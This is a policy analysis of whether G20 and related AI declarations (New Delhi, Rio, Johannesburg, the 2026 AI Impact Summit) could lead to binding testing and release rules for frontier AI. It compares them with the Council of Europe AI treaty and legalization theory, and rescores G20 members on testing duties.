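# Can a G20-style declaration lead to binding rules for testing and releasing frontier AI?

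## What the G20 has declared about AI, and what a declaration is

The G20, or Group of Twenty, is a forum where the governments of large economies discuss shared problems, most of them economic. Its members are the European Union, the African Union and 19 countries: Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. IISD's *G20 Leaders Push Solidarity, Equality, Sustainability for Inclusive Growth* (2025) lists them all. Finance ministers began meeting as the G20 in 1999, after the Asian financial crisis, and heads of government joined in 2008, during the global financial crisis.

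G20 leaders have included passages on artificial intelligence in their summit declarations since 2019. None of these passages requires a government or company to test a powerful AI model before releasing it. Whether such declarations could still lead to binding rules depends first on what a declaration is and what the leaders wrote.

### How the G20 writes a declaration

The G20 presidency passes to a different member each year. Because the G20 has no permanent secretariat, the host organises the meetings and has a good deal of power over what members discuss. When the United States took over on 1 December 2025, it chose three themes (less regulation, affordable energy and new technology), invited Poland, and excluded South Africa's government from every meeting for the year, as Martí Noticias reported in *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*. It also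 cut sixteen working groups to four tracks, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, and made AI and emerging technologies one of three pillars for the leaders' summit in Miami on 14–15 December 2026.

The G20's work during the year is split into two tracks. Finance ministers and central bank governors work in the Finance Track. Nearly everything else, including AI, goes through the Sherpa Track, named after the sherpas, the officials whom leaders appoint to negotiate for them. Ministers and working groups produce their own papers and declarations, which the host of the 2024 summit, G20 Brasil (2024), described as the basis for the leaders' text. The host then circulates a first complete version, the "zero draft", and the sherpas negotiate over it. India's foreign ministry still posts a copy of the G20 (2023) declaration with "Zero Draft" above the table of contents.

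G20 leaders mostly approve a text that their envoys, known as sherpas, have already negotiated, and those negotiations can run very late. In Johannesburg in November 2025, envoys drew up the draft on a Friday and the leaders adopted it the next day, according to Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input*. The South African president's spokesperson then told reporters that the declaration "can't be renegotiated".

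The G20 decides by consensus: nobody votes, and a text passes if no member blocks it. Each government therefore has something close to a veto, though how close has become less clear. All members agreed to the 2024 declaration in Rio de Janeiro, according to G20 Brasil. A year later, the United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit and opposed the text, but the others went ahead. Argentina also stayed out but did not object to the rest issuing a declaration without it, as Dawn noted in *South Africa terms G20 summit ‘win for multilateralism’* (2025).

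A host that cannot get everyone's agreement can publish a statement in its own name. The US presidency did so after the finance ministers' meeting of September 2026, where China had reservations about some paragraphs, according to an Associated Press account in iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. The foreign ministers' meeting in Atlanta at the end of October also closed with a chair's statement, which A News summarised in *G20 foreign ministers conclude Atlanta meeting with focus on energy security* (2026). For AI, this means that a sentence putting a duty on American or Chinese developers needs the assent of Washington or Beijing, or it ends up in a text that one of them has not joined.

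A G20 declaration is at most soft law, meaning written norms that guide conduct without creating a legal duty. States take on legal duties by consenting to them, usually by signing a treaty and ratifying it at home, and no parliament ratifies a G20 declaration. The G20 also has no founding treaty that would give its decisions legal force, and no court or inspectorate to which one member could take a complaint about another.

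G20 leaders distinguish between declarations and binding rules in their drafting. In the G20 Rio declaration, they committed to helping conclude an "international legally binding instrument on plastic pollution" by the end of 2024, and said a United Nations committee would negotiate it in Busan. A declaration can therefore call for a binding rule and set a target date for it, but another body has to write the rule.

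### Frontier AI, testing, deployment and "high-risk"

"AI system" is the broadest term in this debate. Raina and Batra work with the G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks whether governments keep their summit promises. Their *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) uses the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich market economies that writes policy standards. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual surroundings. This covers spam filters as well as chatbots.

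Frontier AI is a much smaller class, made up of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The models in it change as developers release stronger ones, sometimes within weeks, so the class is awkward to define in a rule.

Testing a model means running it on tasks that show what it can do and how it behaves. A tester might check whether the model gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, or whether it breaks into computer networks it was instructed to leave alone. Deploying a model means putting it to use, usually by releasing it to customers or the public. But a developer can also deploy a model inside its own company well before anyone outside sees it, and a rule that covers only release would miss that.

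"High-risk" has two senses. In ordinary policy talk, and in this discussion, a high-risk model is one that can cause severe harm. In the European Union's AI Act, the term refers to a legal class of applications, which the Act defines mainly by what people use them for, such as sorting job applicants or deciding who gets credit. A simple program that ranks CVs can therefore be high-risk under the Act. Capability alone does not put a model in this class, and the Act covers the most capable models under separate provisions.

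### Four texts named after New Delhi

Four international texts on AI have New Delhi in their names or came out of meetings there, and writers regularly confuse them. Only the first is a G20 text.

| Date | Text | Who adopted it | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | G20 New Delhi Declaration | G20 leaders | All G20 business, with one section on AI |
| December 2023 | Ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI | Ministers of the partnership's members | The partnership's role and independence |
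| July 2024 | New Delhi declaration of the Global Partnership on AI | Ministers of the partnership's members | A merger with the OECD's work on AI |
| February 2026 | AI Impact Summit declaration | 90 countries and two organisations | Access to AI, its uses, skills, energy and security |

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) is a group of governments that works with outside experts. In its July 2024 declaration, GPAI (2024) recalled that its ministers had pledged in 2023 to strengthen its "unique and independent identity", and then announced an integrated partnership with the OECD. Although this text is mainly about how GPAI is organised, it comes closer to addressing frontier AI than the G20's does. The ministers acknowledged risks from "particularly advanced AI systems", including risks to safety and security and possible malicious use, but the commitments that follow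 concern only membership, governing bodies and expert groups.

The official text of the 2026 declaration, on the website of India's foreign ministry, lists 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency (AI Impact Summit, 2026). News reports give lower totals because parties were still joining. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations, which matches the total of 88 in Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gave a total of 89 on 23 February. A day later, IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91, as Bangladesh, Costa Rica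 and Guatemala had joined since 21 February.

### The G20 New Delhi Declaration, verb by verb

The AI section of the G20 New Delhi Declaration is one paragraph with three commitments under it. The section uses the word "deployment" once and does not use "frontier" or "testing".

The strongest word in the G20 leaders' statement on AI is "must". The leaders wrote that, to ensure responsible development, deployment and use of AI, eleven items "must be addressed", including safety and regulation, along with fairness, ethics, biases and privacy. In that sentence, they didn't specify who must address these items or how to judge when that has been done. On this wording, a government could address safety by making developers test their models, or just by holding a conference about it.

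Then the leaders promise to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". "Further" can be read as a verb or an adjective. Raina and Batra, who judged governments against this sentence, read it as a verb meaning to help forward. Either way, the leaders have promised talks. "Promote" is also undemanding, because Raina and Batra's definition covers renewing an old effort, so a government need not start anything new.

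The three commitments underneath are no stronger. Leaders "reaffirm" their commitment to the G20 AI Principles of 2019, which repeats an earlier promise. The Principles were non-binding when the G20 first endorsed them, so a government can honour this clause without changing its position. In the same line, leaders promise only to try to share information ("endeavour to share information"). Even if every member succeeded, they would be sharing information on "approaches to using AI to support solutions in the digital economy". That wording covers, for instance, a government's experience of using AI to speed up tax returns, but it would be hard to apply to a report on what a new model did when testers asked it for help with a cyberattack.

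The second commitment sounds firmer because it begins with "will". Members "will pursue a pro-innovation regulatory/governance approach" to AI, but the commitment's wording requires little of them. The slash between "regulatory" and "governance" lets a government choose governance without regulation, for instance by encouraging companies to publish their own policies. Members are also meant to maximise AI's benefits but only take its risks into account. The EU, which has passed a long and detailed AI law, and a US administration that wants fewer rules can both claim to follow this approach.

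The third commitment is to "promote responsible AI" for achieving the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets in areas such as poverty, health and education. It concerns what people use AI for, and a government can meet it by, for example, funding a crop-disease app.

The G20 New Delhi Declaration does not commit any government to test a model, to make a developer test one, or to look at the results of anyone else's tests. The words "safety" and "regulation" leave room for all of these, but a member acts consistently with the declaration whether or not it ever makes testing mandatory.

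Other parts of the same declaration are more exact than the AI section, so the G20's general habits do not explain this vagueness. On crypto-assets, the leaders endorsed recommendations from the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of financial regulators, and asked it to promote their implementation "in a consistent manner globally to avoid regulatory arbitrage". On gender, they committed to halving the digital gender gap by 2030 and asked two international organisations to report every year on a related goal for women's employment. These promises are no more legally binding than the ones on AI, but they come with a responsible body or a number and a date, so outsiders can check on them and regulators can start work. The AI section has none of these. The leaders could have asked an existing organisation to draft a testing standard, but they did not.

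### From the 2019 Principles to Johannesburg

The AI Principles that G20 leaders keep reaffirming come from the OECD's Recommendation on AI, adopted in May 2019. G20 ministers adopted the principles in June, and the leaders endorsed them at their Osaka summit the same month. Raina and Batra list the five headings: inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. A testing rule would fit most naturally under the fourth, but the G20 did not develop that heading into a rule. In Riyadh in 2020, the leaders acknowledged a collection of examples of national policies, and in Rome in 2021 they turned to helping small firms adopt AI.

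In *AI and the G20*, Stal finds little of note in those middle years and credits New Delhi with "a fresh wind of change". This seems generous given the declaration's wording. The 2023 leaders did introduce plans to discuss international governance and pursue a pro-innovation approach, but the only AI document they could cite was the one from 2019.

A year later, in the G20 Rio declaration, the leaders kept most of the New Delhi paragraph word for word, with a few changes. They replaced "responsible" AI with "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and mentioned generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They also recognised a role for the United Nations and added UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics to the documents they reaffirmed. The most telling change is in the sentence on regulation. In New Delhi, members wrote that they "will pursue" an approach that takes risks into account;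 in Rio, they wrote that they "will seek to promote" one that "will limit risks". The new wording strengthens the aim but weakens the promise to reach it. This looks like a bargain between negotiators who wanted different things, although nothing in the text proves that.

The Rio declaration also has a paragraph on AI and workers, in which the leaders welcomed their labour ministers' decision to establish guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Adoption of Leaders' Declaration on Artificial Intelligence at 2024 Brazil G20 Summit*. This is more concrete than anything in the main paragraph because it gives specific officials a task, but it concerns working conditions, not what a model can do before its release.

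The AI section of the 2025 G20 Johannesburg declaration is longer than before, at four paragraphs, but less of it is about rules. The leaders reaffirmed the 2019 Principles, recalled the New Delhi and Rio declarations, and repeated the list of issues that "must be addressed". The section no longer mentions "international governance for AI" or a pro-innovation regulatory approach, and it proposes no other approach to regulation. Members instead promise further discussions "to unlock the full potential of AI", share its benefits and mitigate its risks. Most of the new material is about Africa: access to computing power, training, data, and an AI for Africa Initiative that the leaders describe as a "voluntary platform". These are serious concerns for countries with little computing capacity, but they have no bearing on the testing of frontier models. The United States, where most of the leading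 developers are based, did not attend the summit.

That country then took over the G20 presidency. In September 2026, during its term, ministers agreed on the Carolina Principles, another non-binding text, this time on emerging technologies.

### The AI Impact Summit declaration

The February 2026 declaration belongs to a different series of meetings, which began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and continued in Seoul and Paris. Governments prepared it much as the G20 prepares its texts, by circulating drafts beforehand. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is one such draft, a revised version for EU governments that leaves the number of participating countries blank. Fortune reported that the finished text was due on Friday and came out late on Saturday, with the support of both the United States and China.

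The final list of endorsers includes every G20 member except Argentina, South Africa, Türkiye and the African Union, or 17 of 21. The declaration is therefore decent evidence of what nearly the whole G20, including the two countries with the strongest AI developers, was willing to endorse in early 2026.

Under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI", the participants of the AI Impact Summit called secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust". They said that making AI systems secure is important, and listed "industry-led voluntary measures" first among the means, followed by technical fixes and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". A policy framework could include a testing law if a government thought one appropriate. As in the G20 texts, the wording allows for such a law but gives governments no reason to pass it.

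The declaration omits "safe" from "safe, secure, and trustworthy", the standard phrase in Rio and Johannesburg, and never uses the words "safety" or "risk". It uses "voluntary" ten times. The participants applied that word to nearly every initiative they mentioned, from a charter on spreading access to AI to a set of principles for retraining workers. For most of these initiatives, they used the verb "take note of", which is about the weakest that diplomats have.

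One item touches on testing. The participants recognised the development of a "voluntary and non-binding" Trusted AI Commons, a shared platform that gathers technical resources, tools, benchmarks and best practices for anyone to use and adapt. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for measuring what a model can do, so the platform could help a regulator in a small country with no evaluation team. But governments that endorsed the declaration have not agreed to use those benchmarks or to ask any developer to run them. A developer could still release a model that did badly on one without breaking any commitment made in New Delhi.

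## What makes a testing protocol binding

Political scientists commonly rate how law-like an international commitment is on the three scales set out in *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000). Obligation is the degree to which a commitment legally binds its parties, so that other states can hold them to the rules and procedures of international law. Precision is how clearly the wording defines what the parties are to do. Delegation is how much authority the parties have given to third parties, such as courts or agencies, to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and sometimes write new rules.

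| Scale | Weak end | Middle | Strong end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | The drafters say they intend no legal duty | A legal duty with conditions or escape clauses | An unconditional legal duty |
| Precision | Nobody can tell whether conduct complies | Broad discretion | Only narrow questions of interpretation remain |
| Delegation (disputes) | Political bargaining | Non-binding arbitration | Courts whose decisions bind the parties |
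| Delegation (rule-making) | A forum for negotiations | Coordination standards | Binding regulations with central enforcement |

A commitment can be high on one scale and low on another. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is legally binding and quite precise, but its parties delegated almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise, but its signatories made clear that it was not law. Abbott and colleagues put the Group of 7 in the bottom row of their table, low on all three scales, next to spheres of influence and the balance of power. They do not rate the G20, but the G7 is the body most similar to it.

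Vague wording is less of a problem where a strong institution can interpret it. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits conspiracies "in restraint of trade" without listing them, and American courts have worked out over time what that covers. Few international bodies have such authority, so governments mostly interpret vague international rules for themselves. Precision therefore matters more in international agreements than in domestic law. *The Concept of International Delegation* points out that precision can also be a sign that states have delegated little authority, because the more the drafters settle in the text, the less they leave for anyone else to decide.

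### Legal, precise, monitored, enforced

People arguing about AI often use "binding" to mean any of four things. A duty is legal if breaking it breaks the law. It is precise if an outsider could tell what would count as breaking it. It is monitored if someone other than the party under the duty checks compliance, and enforced if a named body can penalize a party that fails to comply, such as by fining it or shutting it out of a market. The delegation scale ranks monitoring and enforcement together, but it helps to separate them when considering tests of AI models.

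Existing commitments combine these features in different ways. The Non-Proliferation Treaty legally requires its parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith" on nuclear disarmament, but the wording is so loose that it is hard to show a government has failed to comply. Agenda 21, the environmental plan from the 1992 Rio conference, is detailed but not legally binding. The G20 Research Group monitors G20 promises that have no legal force. A statute requiring AI developers to "take reasonable care" before release would create a legal duty without much precision. A company that publishes a list of the tests it will run has made a precise promise, but it may have no legal duty to keep it.

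A duty can be binding even if nobody obeys or enforces it. Abbott and colleagues leave compliance out of their definition so that researchers can study whether more law-like rules lead to more of it. They also reject the idea that law requires a sovereign with the power to coerce, since hardly any international institution would meet that requirement. A lack of enforcement could be harmful with frontier AI, because once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies, and a later fine does not undo the release.

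### Six questions for a testing protocol

"Protocol" is ambiguous too. In treaty law, it often means an agreement that states add to an earlier treaty. In 1985 governments concluded the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, which was binding but mostly written in general terms. Two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which set precise, detailed rules on the substances that deplete ozone. In a laboratory, a protocol is a written procedure for running a test so that different people get comparable results.

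A testing protocol here means a written procedure that sets out who must test which models, for what, and which results bar or restrict release. States could attach one to a treaty, or a single country could write one into its own law without a treaty.

For a testing protocol to be binding, its drafters have to settle six questions. They must specify whom it binds (obligation), which models it covers, which tests apply and which results matter (precision), and who checks compliance and who acts on a breach (delegation).

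1. Whom does it bind? A treaty normally binds states, and a developer feels it only once a state passes a law or takes some other measure. A statute can bind the developer directly.
2. Which models trigger it? Developers need a criterion they can apply before release, such as the amount of computing used in training or the score on a preliminary evaluation. "Frontier AI" is too loose a term for this.
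3. What do the testers test for? The drafters have to name dangers and methods. If they write only "safety", each developer can choose the dangers it is least likely to find.
4. Who checks? It could be the developer, an auditor it pays or a government institute. Whoever does it needs access to the model and enough time with it.
5. Which result bars release? If no result can stop a release, the test produces information and nothing more.
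6. What follows a breach? Somebody needs the power to fine the developer, order it to withdraw the model or keep the model off the market.

A company can settle most of these in its own policy, but it cannot pass a law to bind itself and is unlikely to set a penalty for itself.

### The New Delhi sentence and an imaginary clause

The G20 New Delhi promise of "further discussions on international governance for AI" is a political commitment by the members that has no legal force and places no obligations on developers. No particular model triggers it, and it requires no test whose result could bar a release. The leaders did not ask anyone to monitor compliance, although the G20 Research Group does so on its own initiative. A government would breach the promise only by staying out of practically every discussion of AI governance, and the declaration sets no penalty for doing so.

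On precision, outsiders can tell whether a member has complied with this sentence, but so many activities count as promoting discussion that compliance reveals little about what the government has done to make AI safer. On delegation, the sentence ranks at the very bottom, where states have only a forum for negotiations.

The clause below illustrates how a protocol might settle all six questions. It does not come from any law or proposal, and its figures are placeholders.

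> No developer may release a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or use it internally, until the national AI safety institute has tested it. The institute shall use the methods in Annex A to measure how much the model helps a person without training in biology to make a dangerous pathogen, and whether it can break into a defended computer network without human help. If the model exceeds the limit in Annex A on either measure, the developer may not release or use it until a repeat test shows that added safeguards have brought it below the limit. The regulator shall order any developer that breaches this clause to withdraw the model and fine it up to 5 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

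Lawyers and engineers would find many faults in this draft, starting with the computing threshold. A developer could stop training just short of it, or get the same capability from less computing. A precise rule can also be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues point out that a sign telling people to drive slowly may slow drivers who normally do 50 miles an hour more than a speed limit of 55 would. This is partly why the draft has an annex. If the law lets the institute rewrite Annex A, the tests can change without a new vote in parliament, though changing the threshold in this draft would still require one.

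The clause is also written for one country. If governments put it in a treaty, the same questions would apply to them. Each government would have a duty to pass the law, someone would have to check that it had done so and that its institute was doing honest work, and the other parties would need a response to a government that was lenient with its own companies. This is probably the harder part to negotiate, since governments tend to want their own developers to win.

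### A treaty that prescribes no frontier test

Treaty status alone does not guarantee any of this. In May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of European states separate from the European Union, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which deals with the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened the convention for signature that September. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI.

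Under the treaty text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each party "shall" adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must include monitoring and documentation, and must "require, where appropriate, testing" of systems before first use and again after significant changes. Digital Policy Alert's tracker therefore lists the treaty under "testing requirement" in *Adopted Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law*. That label overstates the obligation, because each party decides when testing is appropriate, what to test for and who does it. The treaty sets no capability threshold and specifies no test result that would stop a release. Parties must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban", but only for certain uses of AI, and they can comply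 by making the assessment and deciding against a ban.

The treaty's exemptions matter a good deal for frontier AI. Parties need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exemption covers much of the period in which a pre-release test would take place. However, the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that a system made available later should in principle comply, including in its design and development. The report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

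The treaty is less strict about private companies, which build most frontier models, than about public authorities. A party must apply the treaty to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, the party must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these can include voluntary measures. A government could therefore meet its binding duty to other states by asking its developers to adopt voluntary measures.

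Every party to the treaty must do something about private actors, and some have chosen the stricter option. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's obligations to them, and the EU says it will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures". Hoxtell expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the treaty's effectiveness, though "exemptions" is a little strong given that every party must act. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, partly attributes the treaty's handling of public and private actors to its negotiation inside a human rights organisation. This also helps explain why the treaty has so little on what models can do.

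A follow-up body, the Conference of the Parties, would discuss problems, recommend interpretations and help parties settle disputes amicably. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that, and would set up an independent domestic body to oversee compliance. The conference could not fine or suspend a government for failing to test. Under the final clauses the Council of Europe (2024) adopted, parties settle disputes through negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, and any party can leave with about three months' notice.

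The treaty is not yet in force, so none of these mechanisms is operating. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. By late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, the treaty still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

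Five G20 members have signed: Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. China and India took no part in the negotiations and cannot sign. They could join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation, and with the consent of every party.

The AI treaty is formally high on obligation, though phrases like "where appropriate" weaken individual duties. It is low on precision and delegation. Abbott and colleagues put the 1985 ozone convention in the same category, along with an older Council of Europe treaty on national minorities. The ozone case gives some reason for hope, because governments went from a vague convention to a precise protocol in two years. The AI treaty's negotiators left room for the same step by writing in the preamble that "further instruments" may supplement it. So far, though, too few governments have ratified even the existing treaty.

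### The case for soft law, and the case against

If a treaty can be this weak, governments might do better with texts that aren't law. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) argues that different forms suit different circumstances, and that states, firms and activists often prefer the softer ones because they have real advantages. States disagree about norms for AI and guard their sovereignty over it closely, and *The Concept of Legalization*, which Abbott and Snidal co-wrote, argues that states tend to choose soft forms under those conditions.

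The Council of Europe's experience with its AI treaty supports the usual arguments for soft law, starting with speed. The Council's expert committee finished a paper on possible elements of a treaty in December 2021, and almost five years later the treaty binds nobody. The AI Impact Summit declaration needed no ratification, so it was complete when governments endorsed it. Soft law also attracts more participants. The declaration had 92 endorsers in New Delhi, including China, while the treaty has 21 signatories. Soft texts are easier to revise, too. An amendment to the treaty takes effect only after every party has accepted it, whereas G20 leaders reworded their sentence on AI regulation between one summit and the next.

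The most persuasive argument for voluntary testing rules seems to be that they are easier to revise, since a test that was hard for last year's models may be useless for evaluating this year's. But this supports putting the tests in a flexible annex more than it supports making the duty to test voluntary. Parliament can write the duty into law and let a technical body update the tests. The argument that voluntary rules attract more signatories is weaker than it looks, because many governments will sign a text that requires almost nothing of them.

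Abbott and colleagues write that non-binding declarations can over time shape what states do and expect, and lead to customary law or firmer agreements. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights was explicitly aspirational, and a later covenant with binding obligations spelled out concepts that it had only sketched. Declarations have also fed into the AI treaty, which is binding. Its drafters took the definition of an AI system from the OECD, took into account the OECD's AI Principles (the source of the G20's own), and drew inspiration from the declaration of the 2023 Bletchley summit. But the treaty also took on the generality of these texts. Some soft law doesn't need to become binding, such as the Basel standards for banks, which regulators follow widely.

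The main objection to soft law is that it leaves nobody with a remedy. Abbott and colleagues explain that under a binding agreement a state can make legal claims against another and pursue them through legal procedures, while under a non-binding one it can only appeal to norms and apply political pressure. They are cautious about how much this matters in practice and call for more research, but they observe that states take great care over which kind of text they sign, which suggests that governments think it matters. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds that companies and other groups now take part in much of AI diplomacy, but states still decide the agenda, the wording and how to carry out soft commitments. A government therefore largely judges for itself whether it has kept a soft commitment.

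Critics also worry that governments can use a grand text as cover for doing nothing. Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer whose analysis appears in Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), calls the Council of Europe's AI treaty "expressive hard law", meaning that a government that signs gains a reputation for backing the first binding AI treaty without having to change much at home straight away. Even so, Portfolio notes, a signatory must already refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. A G20 declaration offers similar credit without even that duty. The critics' charge is plausible but not well established, because it is hard to prove that any government would have acted sooner without a text to point to.

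How much the missing remedy matters depends on what developers are asked to do. According to Abbott and colleagues, states sometimes use non-binding rules for coordination standards, which parties have reason to follow as long as they expect others to do the same. A shared format for test reports is like this. It saves everyone work, so developers might well adopt one without a law. But a developer that respects a bar on release could lose months of sales while its rivals carry on, so each has a reason to release anyway, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did.

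## How the gap between declarations and rules has been measured

In the G20 Research Group's final assessment of the New Delhi promise on AI, published in November 2024, Raina and Batra gave full marks to all 20 members they scored. They scored every member except the African Union, which had joined only at that summit. Researchers who have counted binding laws, or rated the institutions that oversee AI, have reached much less favorable conclusions, mostly because they chose to measure different things.

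### A perfect score for New Delhi

The G20 Research Group scores selected commitments rather than whole declarations. It picked nine from the New Delhi declaration, on subjects such as food systems and the gender pay gap. One was the promise to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". The researchers gathered what each member had done between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024 and scored it on a three-point scale.

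| Score | What the member had done |
|---|---|
| +1 | Promoted international cooperation on AI and furthered discussions on its international governance |
| 0 | Promoted cooperation, but not discussions on governance |
| −1 | Neither |

The group also converts the average to a percentage, so that −1 becomes 0 per cent, 0 becomes 50 per cent and +1 becomes 100 per cent.

The rule is easy to satisfy. Under the guidelines, a member counted as promoting cooperation if it shared information with other countries, took part in an international organisation, or made a "verbal reference affirmation", which seems to mean speaking up for the commitment. To further discussions on governance, it had to take action aimed at developing or assessing norms, rules or standards for AI, and taking part in talks about a possible standard would seem to qualify. A member could meet both conditions without adopting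 a rule or ensuring that anyone tested a model.

The group's earlier, interim assessment shows how little a country had to do to avoid the lowest score. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe AI for sustainable development by consensus. Raina and Batra (2024), in *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Interim Compliance Report*, described Argentina's agreement to that resolution as strong action to promote international cooperation. On that reasoning, every G20 country earned at least a 0 by joining the consensus, which made a −1 nearly impossible and effectively reduced the three-point scale to two points.

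Members did not get full marks automatically, though. The interim report covered the period to 19 May 2024, and its average was +0.90, or 95 per cent, because Argentina and Mexico each scored 0. Argentina had by then held a seminar on web accessibility and AI and a regional conference on AI and "digital sovereignty", and regulation came up at both. The researchers still judged that Argentina had not taken strong action on governance discussions, even with these events and a UN resolution.

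Argentina's score rose to +1 in the final report. The new evidence Raina and Batra listed included two steps from May 2024. Argentina joined a group of countries that support a voluntary set of AI principles, and it took part in adopting the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which it has not since signed. Both steps came before the interim report's cut-off date, so at least part of the improvement reflects evidence the researchers found later rather than new action by Argentina.

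This kind of scoring has a good defence. The researchers were checking whether governments kept their promise, which was to cooperate and talk. Marking members down for failing to pass testing laws would have meant scoring a promise that no leader made. The researchers also publish their rule and their evidence, which runs to about 85 pages on AI alone, so anyone who disagrees with a score can go through the same material and argue for another. And because they apply the same rule to every member, a government can't easily claim that it was singled out.

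This seems right within its limits, but "100 per cent compliance" with an AI commitment doesn't show whether AI has become safer.

### The same members, scored on a duty to test

To show the size of the gap more clearly, the rescoring below keeps the G20 Research Group's scale and members but measures whether each member had adopted a binding duty on developers to test frontier models before release by 10 October 2024. A member gets +1 for such a duty, 0 for a binding rule that addresses testing but falls short of that duty, and −1 for neither. The rescoring is original to this report, and the G20 Research Group had no part in it.

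| Score | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | European Union, France, Germany, Italy | 4 |
| 0 | China, United States | 2 |
| −1 | Argentina, Australia, Brazil, Canada, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, South Korea, Türkiye, United Kingdom | 14 |

The average is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 14 × −1) ÷ 20 = −10 ÷ 20 = −0.50, which is 25 per cent on the group's percentage scale, compared with 100 per cent for the original question.

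Several of these scores are arguable, including the EU's. The AI Act, which EU legislators adopted in June 2024, requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, but this duty began to apply only in August 2025, and the article imposing it doesn't require the evaluation to come before release. France, Germany and Italy get their +1 only because EU law applies to them directly. If the scoring required members to pass their own laws, these three would drop to −1 and the average would fall to −0.80, or 10 per cent.

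The scores for China and the United States could be higher or lower. Since August 2023, China has required a security assessment for public generative AI services that could sway public opinion, though the requirement is mostly about the content they produce. In the United States, an executive order from October 2023 told the Commerce Department to make developers report the results of their safety tests, but it did not require developers to run any. Counting both measures in full raises the average to −0.40, while counting neither lowers it to −0.60.

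South Korea's parliament passed its AI law in December 2024, after the period closed. The −1 scores for Argentina, Indonesia, Mexico, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye are the least certain, because they rest on the absence of any well-known law and not on a systematic search. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) did search most of the others systematically for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. As late as July 2026, they found almost no binding evaluation duties outside the EU.

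Under the harshest reasonable reading, the EU scores 0, because its duty did not yet apply, and every other member scores −1, which makes the average −0.95. The average therefore ranges from −0.95 to −0.40, depending on how one treats six members.

A stricter question also misses some relevant activity. The United Kingdom gets −1, the same score as countries that had done nothing about frontier models, although its government institute was already testing such models by agreement with developers. The table therefore shows little about where the expertise was in October 2024.

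### Provision by provision in twenty jurisdictions

Schwab and colleagues made a much more detailed count. They studied "AI middle powers", their term for jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but have influence as markets, regional rule-makers or participants in international talks. Their sample has nineteen countries and territories plus the European Union, and eleven of the twenty are G20 members. This definition excludes the United States and China, where most frontier models are built.

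The team used the texts of laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills, not summaries or news reports. They split each document into provisions, usually one per section, and kept those that fell into four areas: assessing systemic risk, evaluating and verifying models, prohibiting uses or capabilities and watching for breaches, and reporting serious incidents. For each provision, they recorded the document's legal force and, separately, the strength of the provision's wording. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded a "confirmed absence", which distinguishes a country with no rule from one that nobody had checked. Outside experts then reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

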